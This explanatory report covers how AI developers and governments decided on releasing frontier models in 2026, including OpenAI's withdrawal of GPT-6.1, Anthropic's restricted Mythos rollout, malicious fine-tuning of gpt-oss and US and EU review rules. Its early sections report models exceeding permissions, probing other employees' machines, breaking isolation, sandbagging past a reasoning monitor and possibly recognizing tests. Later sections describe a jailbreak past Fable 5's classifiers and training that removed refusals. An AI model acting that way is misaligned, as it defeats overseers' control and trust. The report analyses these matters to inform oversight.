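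Before staff can use a new model, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easy it is to monitor, according to 日本時事新聞. A model that states in its reasoning that it intends to cheat, for example, is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. Some tests check for a particular failure, such as getting around a security restriction. In others, OpenAI replays records of staff's work with Codex to see how the new model tends to behave. OpenAI also installs the same classifiers against cyber and biological misuse that it uses for the public.

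Once staff have the model, OpenAI monitors all their use of it. People who use it in Codex generally have to let an automatic reviewer check risky actions.

Before public release, OpenAI runs more alignment tests and attacks its own safeguards in the ways that it and outside companies did with Astra. It also reviews the alerts from staff use to see whether the model's behavior has changed.

Alerts from staff use are valuable because they come from real work. OpenAI had paused the staff trial of the long-running model. Before restoring access, it replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new monitoring. The new system caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the actions the monitoring missed to be low severity.

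In one of those missed cases, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried and failed to access some that belonged to other employees. Another reviewer might have taken this more seriously. Two months later, OpenAI gave unauthorized action as one of its two reasons for dropping GPT-6.1.

### Safety cases as a condition for continuing

On the day it dropped GPT-6.1, OpenAI published its first guidelines for the safety cases it would like developers to make before continuing frontier training. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves. OpenAI accepts that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models develop complex new behavior at each level of capability.

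Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, identified four kinds of argument that a developer could make:

- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- The controls around it are strong enough to prevent one.
- The model could cause a catastrophe but can be trusted not to.
- Credible AI advisers judge that the model is safe, an option meant for much more powerful systems.

Astra's Critical rating makes it hard to argue that the model could not do serious harm with cyberattacks. During research, OpenAI can still argue that its controls are strong enough. A public release gives many more people access and puts the model to work in places OpenAI does not control, so the argument for safety depends more on whether the model can be trusted. GPT-6.1's test results weakened that argument. OpenAI could therefore judge the model unfit for customers and still keep its base model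 for research without contradicting itself.

By the same reasoning, a developer that relies mainly on isolation has to show in its safety case for continued training that the isolation works. The incident of 20 September was direct evidence that it did not. OpenAI was right to treat the failure as a reason to stop, even though the model was far from release.

A safety case also has to convince someone other than its author, because a developer that approves its own safety case has an incentive to find it persuasive, especially when a competitor is about to launch.

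### How far to trust tests of conduct

Independent experts welcomed OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 but had doubts about the process. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science at City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that OpenAI was right to withhold it, but that the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

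The comparison with brakes is useful up to a point, but carmakers have agreed standards for testing brakes, and AI developers have no agreed limit on how often an agent may exceed its permissions. GPT-6 Astra presumably exceeds its permissions occasionally too, despite its clean results on OpenAI's tests. OpenAI has not given a number for how much misconduct is acceptable.

Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wanted independent oversight of such decisions. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called for enforceable rules led by governments and thought that talk of slowing down was beside the point. Jackson credited OpenAI for its caution but argued that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product. An outside body would have the same difficulty measuring conduct, but it could at least demand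 the scores, and it would not lose sales by blocking a release.

Barez also warned against fixing the test result instead of the model. A developer can train a model to do better on the tests it failed without removing the cause of the failure. If OpenAI had retrained GPT-6.1 until it passed both evaluations, passing would have been little evidence of a fix unless the model also improved on tests not used in the retraining.

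Even a good test may miss rare misconduct. If a model does nothing wrong in *n* independent tests, its true rate of misconduct could be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. A hundred clean tests are therefore compatible with a rate of about 3%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean tests. At that rate, an agent that carried out a million tasks a day would misbehave about 100 times a day.

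Testing one agent may not be enough, because a model that stays within its permissions when it works alone might not do so in a large group. Baronchelli said his research had found that the behavior of interacting agents cannot always be predicted from testing each one alone, and that group size can change the outcome. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a single mathematical problem.

A model may also recognize a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Suppose a model misbehaves at a true rate *r*, but recognizes a share *q* of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will then measure a rate of (1 − *q*)*r*. If the model recognizes 90% of the tests, they will measure only a tenth of the true rate.

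A model might recognize OpenAI's decoy test as a test, because an easy target next to an impossible task may look like bait. GPT-6 Astra's score of zero would be less reassuring if the model had noticed it was being tested.

A model that recognizes a test would usually look better than it is, so a failed conduct test tends to be stronger evidence than a passed one. This supports OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1, with two reservations. A model might misbehave in a test because it treats an artificial situation as a game. The newer GPT-6.1 could also have scored worse than GPT-6 Astra without behaving any worse in real use, if Astra recognized more of the tests.

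Replaying real work makes a test harder for the model to recognize, which is one advantage of OpenAI's use of Codex records. Watching staff use the model on live tasks is even more realistic, but any misconduct then has real consequences.

Developers can also read a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognized a test or intends to deceive someone. Forlini noted that research, including work at Anthropic, has found that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning.

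The sandbagging experiment on GPT-6 Astra is a reason to be cautious about that reassurance. OpenAI had told the model to hide wrong answers, and the program reading its reasoning missed most of them. OpenAI's staff would have had to judge GPT-6.1's honesty with similar tools.

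## Choosing between limited access, staged release and open weights

A developer that cancels a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, gives up any good the model could have done. If the main worry is misuse rather than the model's own behavior, the developer has other options. It can limit the model to its own staff, give selected partners access, or offer the public a version with some abilities blocked. It can also publish the weights, which is the only one of these options it cannot reverse.

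### What speaks for each choice

| Choice | Who can benefit | Main remaining danger | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model internal | The developer's staff | The model damages the developer's own systems, or someone steals it | Yes |
| Admit selected partners | The partners and the people who rely on them | A partner leaks or misuses its access | Yes |
| Release a restricted version | Anyone, for most tasks | Users get around the restrictions | Yes, for future use |
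| Publish the weights | Anyone, for any task | Anyone can remove the safeguards | No |

Internal use exposes a model to the fewest people and gives the developer time to learn what the model can do. But it does little for anyone outside the company, and while the developer waits, another company's model may find software flaws that the unreleased model could have helped fix.

Limiting access to selected partners works best when a small group can use the model to protect everyone else, as the makers of browsers and operating systems can by fixing flaws in their software. Biology has no close equivalent. A few dozen laboratories with early access to a model could not protect the world's population from a new virus within a few months.

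A restricted version reaches far more people, but the developer has to block dangerous uses without blocking too many useful ones. This is hard in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing.

A developer can also apply the idea of GPT-2's staged release by widening access in steps, from its own staff to the public. This helps only if the developer is willing to stop when something goes wrong.

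### Claude Mythos Preview

Early in training, Anthropic saw signs that Claude Mythos Preview would be very capable, and worried that the model might damage the company's internal systems. It therefore spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment before giving staff wide access, a step it had not taken with earlier models. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February 2026.

In tests, Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws not yet known to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided to offer the model only to a small number of partners, for defensive work.

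| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff | Early version of Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations | Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, once they met security requirements | Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | The public | Claude Fable 5, with safeguards |
| 9 June | Existing users of Mythos Preview | Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 without the cyber safeguards |

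Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, named after the partner scheme, lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. The other organisations build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. It made that judgement separately from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which did not require the restriction. The company had concluded that catastrophic risk from the model was low, and it thought the risk from new chemical or biological weapons would stay low even after a general release.

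A developer that restricts a model on its own judgement can respond to a danger it did not foresee when it wrote its rules. But outsiders have no written standard for when the restriction should end. Anthropic's condition for ending its restriction was having safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse, but it did not say in advance how it would measure that.

The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Mythos* that Mythos Preview was the first model since GPT-2 that its developer initially withheld from the public altogether. He considered the two cases very different because OpenAI had acted on a general fear in 2019, while releasing Mythos Preview could have given anyone with a credit card working attacks on almost all important software.

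The restriction was meant to give defenders time to fix that software and Anthropic time to build better safeguards. The company expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and some might release theirs without protections.

### What defenders did with the time

Defenders found flaws much faster than they could fix them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities (those of high or critical severity). Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

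Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use. Volunteers maintain many of them, and companies and governments depend on the results. Anthropic's figures for serious flaws in these projects show where the work slowed down:

| Stage reached by 22 May | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview estimated that the flaw was serious | 6,202 |
| People had checked it | 1,752 |
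| They confirmed that it was real | 1,587 |
| They confirmed that it was real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported a serious flaw to the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers had fixed it | 75 |

(The 530 include some flaws that maintainers had asked to receive before anyone checked them, so the last two rows are not strictly a subset of the row above.)

Of the model's findings that people checked, about nine in ten were real flaws. The delay came from checking the findings, writing reports and preparing fixes. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

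The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gave a broader count for the same date. Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings to 281 open-source projects, and maintainers had confirmed fixes for 97 of the findings, or about 6%.

Anthropic gave two reasons to expect a better result later: most maintainers were still within the 90 days they normally have before a flaw becomes public, and some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. But it acknowledged that Mythos Preview was adding work for people who already had too much.

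Companies with their own security staff benefited more from the early access because they could fix their own code without waiting for a volunteer. Mozilla made 271 fixes, more than three times the number of serious flaws that all the open-source maintainers together had fixed. Even a weaker model could help such companies. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a product for companies scanning their own code, customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

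This comparison is rough because the 2,100 flaws were not necessarily serious, but it suggests that many defenders lacked time and staff more than access to the strongest model. Anthropic's spending nevertheless favored access, with up to $100 million of model use compared with $4 million in donations. Partners can use the model to find flaws and write patches, but a maintainer still has to review each patch.

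The figures also complicate the case for a longer restriction, because at the pace of the first weeks, most of the known flaws in open-source code would still have been unrepaired after a few more months. A developer planning a similar scheme might do better to pay for maintainers' time before sending them reports.

### Who had to wait, and how Anthropic ran the scheme

Anthropic's choice of partners left out nearly everyone who might have benefited. The company estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. After the June expansion, it had admitted about 200 organisations, or at most around one in a thousand of that number.

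The first group included few organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware. Anthropic added more of them in June, along with organisations from over 15 countries. For the two months before that, a hospital or water company outside the scheme relied on its software suppliers being in it.

Choosing suppliers first is well justified because when a company repairs an operating system, all its customers can install the repair. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its new partners could affect more than 100 million people. But some launch partners, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so early access may also have helped them compete with smaller firms that had to wait.

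Other complaints concerned the evidence. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that partners had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic would not release details. He also rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

Anthropic withheld details because an attacker could use a description of an unrepaired flaw. It said it would publish more once people had installed the fixes. Until then, outsiders had to trust its totals. The risk of attack is a weaker justification for problems in basic record-keeping. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings after five months and reported many discrepancies. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, so its dates did not show when each finding was added.

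The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that Anthropic missed its own policy's deadline for publishing an assessment of the model's risks. The policy requires an assessment when Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report, and Anthropic published one in the system card on 7 April.

A limited preview makes such deadlines ambiguous, because a model can reach outside users before the company announces it. A developer can avoid disputes by deciding in advance whether its duties begin when the first partner gets access or when it announces the model.

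### Claude Fable 5 and the end of the wait

On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a new model of the same class as Mythos Preview, which never went on general sale. The release came nine weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and 15 weeks after its staff began using it.

Fable 5's misuse classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. The older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests instead, and Anthropic tells the user. A user whose request is wrongly flagged therefore still gets help, whereas OpenAI's safeguards on Astra can stop a customer's task altogether.

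Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious so that it could release the model sooner. They were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but the effect varied widely by subject. Most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus 4.8 instead, so a biologist might hardly ever get an answer from the new model, while a novelist might never notice the restriction.

Anthropic also began keeping all business customers' traffic on models of this class for 30 days, to help it detect attacks spread over many requests. Customers with harmless uses therefore had to accept less privacy to use these models.

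The evidence for the safeguards was good but incomplete. Fable 5 made no progress in cyber tests in which nobody tried to evade the classifiers. People invited to attack the defences spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of request, but AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent every such jailbreak, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough for it to catch the attackers.

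On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it described its own safeguards as "robust enough for a general release". It may have been waiting for final test results, or it may have changed its mind about how much protection was enough. A published standard would have let outsiders tell which.

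Anthropic based some steps in the rollout on computing capacity rather than safety. It included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for two weeks and then planned to charge extra until it had enough capacity. A US government order also temporarily suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

After the public release, Anthropic continued to offer the less restricted models only to approved users. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that a later version, Mythos 5.1, also went to a small set of vetted organisations. Offering two versions let the company give the public most of the model's usefulness without waiting for defenders to finish their repairs.

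### gpt-oss and the worst-case test

Anthropic could have tightened Fable 5's classifiers the day after launch. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot make a similar change after release, so it has to resolve its doubts beforehand.

OpenAI had planned to release an open-weight model in June 2025. It moved the date to later that summer, then postponed the release indefinitely on 11 July, saying it needed time for further safety tests. It published the model, gpt-oss, in August.

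Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as possible through further training, which they called malicious fine-tuning (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Developers of earlier open models had often reported how reliably their models refused dangerous requests, but this was weak evidence of safety because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

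The OpenAI team imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. It used the larger version of gpt-oss, with about 120 billion parameters, and the company's own reinforcement learning methods. The experiment had three parts:

- To remove refusals, the team rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.
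- To increase its biological ability, the team trained it to search the web and to answer questions from specialist datasets. It also had another model put mistakes into laboratory procedures so that gpt-oss could practise finding them.
- To increase its hacking ability, the team gave it a computer terminal and 264 challenges from hacking competitions. It blocked websites that contained the solutions.

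The team compared the results with those of other open models and o3, an OpenAI model available only as a hosted service. OpenAI had rated o3 below its High threshold, so a model that did no better was unlikely to reach it.

The biology training improved the model's performance, though part of the gain came from removing refusals. On OpenAI's own tests, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on specialists' unwritten knowledge and lower on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1 with web access. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

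The hacking training made little difference. The altered model scored below o3 on every test and completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of its failures came from managing time badly, struggling with tools and abandoning promising approaches too early, and had little to do with security.

The team also asked how far repeated attempts could make up for limited skill, and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to raise its success rate to 75%. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching for flaws in a private copy of the software, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

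OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI also examined whether the release would significantly advance open models' abilities in biology, and found that on most tests some other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

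The comparison with other open models probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because the team did not give those models the same malicious training. But gpt-oss's own scores could understate what it can do, because the training data was fairly small and contained no examples of real zero-day attacks. A more complex set of tools might also have produced better scores.

An attacker could also restore knowledge that OpenAI had left out. The company had roughly halved the amount of some biology data in the original training. The team found no sign that this had made the model worse at biology than expected, which suggests that attackers might gain little by adding the data back and that the filtering had not provided much protection.

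The test can only estimate what attackers could do with 2025 methods, but open weights stay available indefinitely. Someone can apply a better training method to them years later, when the developer has no way to respond. A developer therefore needs a wider safety margin for open weights than for a hosted model with the same score.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledged a further difficulty with comparing a release only with existing open models. If each new open model scores 3 points higher than the last on a dangerous ability, no single release looks important, but after ten of them anyone can download a model that scores 30 points higher. The team recommended also considering the absolute level of risk, and warned that even small open models might eventually reach High.

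### Kimi K3.1 Pro

By October 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI faced this problem with a far stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model had become much better at hacking during training, although Moonshot had not set out to make it a hacking model. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the ability to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the general coding tasks.

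Moonshot then measured the effect. Its test used recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, including the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the source code, a short hint and a working copy of the program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

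| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts had a small effect, reducing the new model's improvement over K3 by about a sixth, from 57.2 percentage points to 47.7. Maier praised Moonshot for publishing the comparison but noted that 81% was still a high score for a model that anyone would be able to download.

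Even that figure describes only the model as Moonshot released it. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss assumed that attackers would retrain the model, and someone with K3.1 Pro's weights could put hacking tasks back into its training. A score measured after such retraining would be more useful for deciding whether to publish the weights.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, Moonshot said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The cuts to the model's hacking ability lowered its score from above that of DeepSeek's open model to below it.

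That principle doesn't account for differences in access. A closed model's most dangerous abilities may be available only to approved users, as Mythos 5's were. A criminal without approval gains a new ability when an equivalent model becomes free to download, even if the most advanced closed models remain stronger. A stricter principle would be to compare the open model with what people can already use without approval.

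The UK institute's results support this concern. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest. It described K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to reach that level. Moonshot's test had put DeepSeek's model slightly ahead, but it measured attacks on single programs, while AISI's required the models to move through whole networks.

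K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of AISI's tasks, and the testers did not need to alter it. Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack cost about $42.

Moonshot argued that open weights also help defenders, since more organisations can inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Many organisations left out of Project Glasswing would benefit, and they could use the model without sending private code to another company. But Glasswing showed that finding flaws was no longer the slowest part of the work. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, so the benefit to defenders depends on how quickly they can act on what the model finds.

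Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in two steps. On 23 October, its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced that customers could use the model through the company's apps and programming interface, and that the weights would follow by 4 November. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, 12 days after the launch. It had left a similar gap for K3. That model launched on 16 July, according to Fortune (2026), and its weights came out on 27 July, according to the news site Forkast.

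During such a gap, the developer can watch how people use the hosted model, and outsiders can test it, while there is still time to decide against publishing the weights. Forkast reported that British and American government testers published a preliminary assessment of K3 four days before its weights came out, and found that its safeguards had not stopped it from carrying out offensive cyber operations. Moonshot still published the weights. For K3.1 Pro, AISI's results came 34 days after the weights, too late to affect the decision.

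## Passing a government review before release

AISI tests models but has no power to block them, so it could not have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro even with earlier results. Until the summer of 2026 the United States had a similar arrangement, in which the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested models that developers agreed to share. Then in June, federal officials caused one company to take its newest models offline and persuaded another to limit a launch for nearly two weeks. In both cases, they had no AI-specific law to rely on.

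### The June executive order

On its first day in office, the Trump administration cancelled a Biden-era requirement for developers to submit safety tests to the government. But in May 2026, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change of approach.

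On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He had shelved an earlier version less than two weeks before. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, the earlier version would have required companies to hand over models 90 days in advance, and the final one cut this to 30 days.

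Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get it early.

Under the order, the review period ends when the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, though news reports often described it as 30 days before public release. The public may therefore wait longer. If a full 30-day review were followed by a two-week preview, the model would become generally available 44 days after the government first got it.

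Sharing a model is voluntary, and under section 3(c) the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or approval. An article on the legal site Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have made the review mandatory without a new act of Congress or some existing power, and the order cites no such power. The order also gives companies no enforceable rights, so a developer could not use it in court to make officials finish on time.

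Trump gave agencies 60 days to work out the details. The two best-known interventions happened during that period, before a procedure existed.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government helped test Claude Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before Anthropic released the model on 9 June. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals anywhere, including those it employed.

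The government was worried about a jailbreak. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and the model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic learned these details gradually. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company wrote that the letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

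Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends to tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists the two powers he cited. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

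Lawyers doubted that these powers reached so far. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using software remotely did not count as an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to let the department regulate such access. The law firm Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking ability gave some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog also argued that the export rules were a strained fit. One Anthropic customer, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

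Anthropic then tested how much the jailbreak helped attackers. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all eight other models it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. If this is right, removing Fable 5 did little to stop attackers from doing what this technique allowed. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but it named the models, so Amazon and the government could repeat the comparison.

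The company also trained a new misuse classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but it interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. That makes the original order harder to justify, since the old safeguards had prompted it.

*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners on 26 June, citing "significant progress" in the talks. He lifted the remaining controls four days later and announced the decision on X (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the public lost access to it.

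Anthropic said it wanted the government to have the power to block releases, under a law with a fair and transparent process "grounded in technical facts". But it objected that a narrow jailbreak was too weak a reason to recall a product that it said had reached hundreds of millions of people. Every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so Anthropic believed that applying the same standard to all of them would stop nearly all new releases.

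The dispute showed that there was no agreed scale for how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and proposed scoring a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison is correct. Such a scale would help a government decide whether a jailbreak requires a recall or can wait for a fix.

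### GPT-5.6

On the day Lutnick partly relented, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models, Terra and Luna, but offered them only to a small group of partners at the government's request. Quartz (2026) reported that there were roughly 20 partners and that Sol's abilities in coding, biology and cybersecurity had drawn officials' attention.

OpenAI's own tests were less alarming. The company wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that Sol had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, and some of the pieces needed for an attack, but had not built a complete attack by itself. Sol was therefore below the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and OpenAI could have released it under its own framework with the safeguards required for a High model.

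The government used no legal instrument. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI submitted customers' names and officials gave feedback. Sam Altman put it more bluntly to his staff, saying the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *The Federal Gate* (Park, 2026).

CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that it would launch the model publicly two days later. Axios described this as a green light from the administration, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release.

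The official was legally right, because OpenAI could have refused. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its two best models to an order that came without warning. OpenAI said it agreed because this seemed the best way to reach broad availability within weeks. It probably expected that refusing would delay the release longer than the preview would, whether or not anyone in government had threatened it.

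The preview lasted 13 days. OpenAI might have waited some of that time anyway, since it had planned for human experts to spend two more weeks attacking its safeguards before the full launch. It also cited uncertainty about the model as a reason for releasing it in phases. The government's request clearly determined who could use GPT-5.6 in late June, but it could have delayed the public launch by anywhere from zero to 13 days, or by more if OpenAI would otherwise have launched before the preview began.

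OpenAI objected to the arrangement as a long-term practice, arguing that such previews keep the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and the cyber defenders the government wanted to help.

### What the process had become by December

The administration finished its framework by the deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through it with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that only selected companies would see the details.

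Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on that meeting, whom Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the framework cites:

- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but clearly defines neither of these terms.
- It excludes open models and places no restrictions on them after release.
- During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
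- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, with no single office in charge.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Tests of a nearly finished model better reflect the product customers will get, but they leave the developer less time to fix any problems the testers find. The developer also can't run the review alongside most of its own testing, so the 30 days are more likely to lengthen its schedule.

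If the limits on access also apply to the developer's own staff, few employees might use the model for a month, and the developer would then have less evidence from real work when it decides whether to launch.

In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had still not released the framework. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found that it was still unreleased on 13 October, and that it was unclear which models it covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to AISI because its tests can influence a release only if it has access to the model before launch.

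On 29 September, Trump added a public agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies signed it: Nvidia, Meta, Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump said the one-page document was "morally binding". It asks for four layers of checks, among them independent oversight by a board and assessments by evaluators from outside the company (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

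The accord mentions possible future laws but leaves safety to the companies for now. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility. The accord changes little for release decisions. A developer that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, but no penalty in the text has been reported.

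By December 2026, an American developer with a very capable closed model could expect to be invited to a confidential review and could legally decline. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the review framework is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had made much the same argument in June, after the Fable and GPT-5.6 interventions. These critics are right that companies face pressure, but a licensing system would make it unlawful to launch without approval, and nothing published in 2026 did that. OpenAI slowed Astra in August under its own framework.

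### What the European Union requires

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules with fines since August 2026. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add other models to the group.

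The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, and protect the model against theft. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 explains how a company can show that it has done this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Signatories write a safety framework and give the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model's risks and safeguards.

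| | United States, late 2026 | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models | Covered if the NSA's director designates them | Covered if they pose systemic risk |
| Open weights | Excluded | Covered if they pose systemic risk |
| What officials receive | Access to the model, if the developer agrees | Notice that the model exists, then documents about its risks |
| When they receive it | Up to 30 days before trusted partners do | Notice within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold; under the code, the risk report normally by launch |
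| Approval before launch | Not legally required | Not required |
| Power to remove a model | Export controls, on disputed legal grounds | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |

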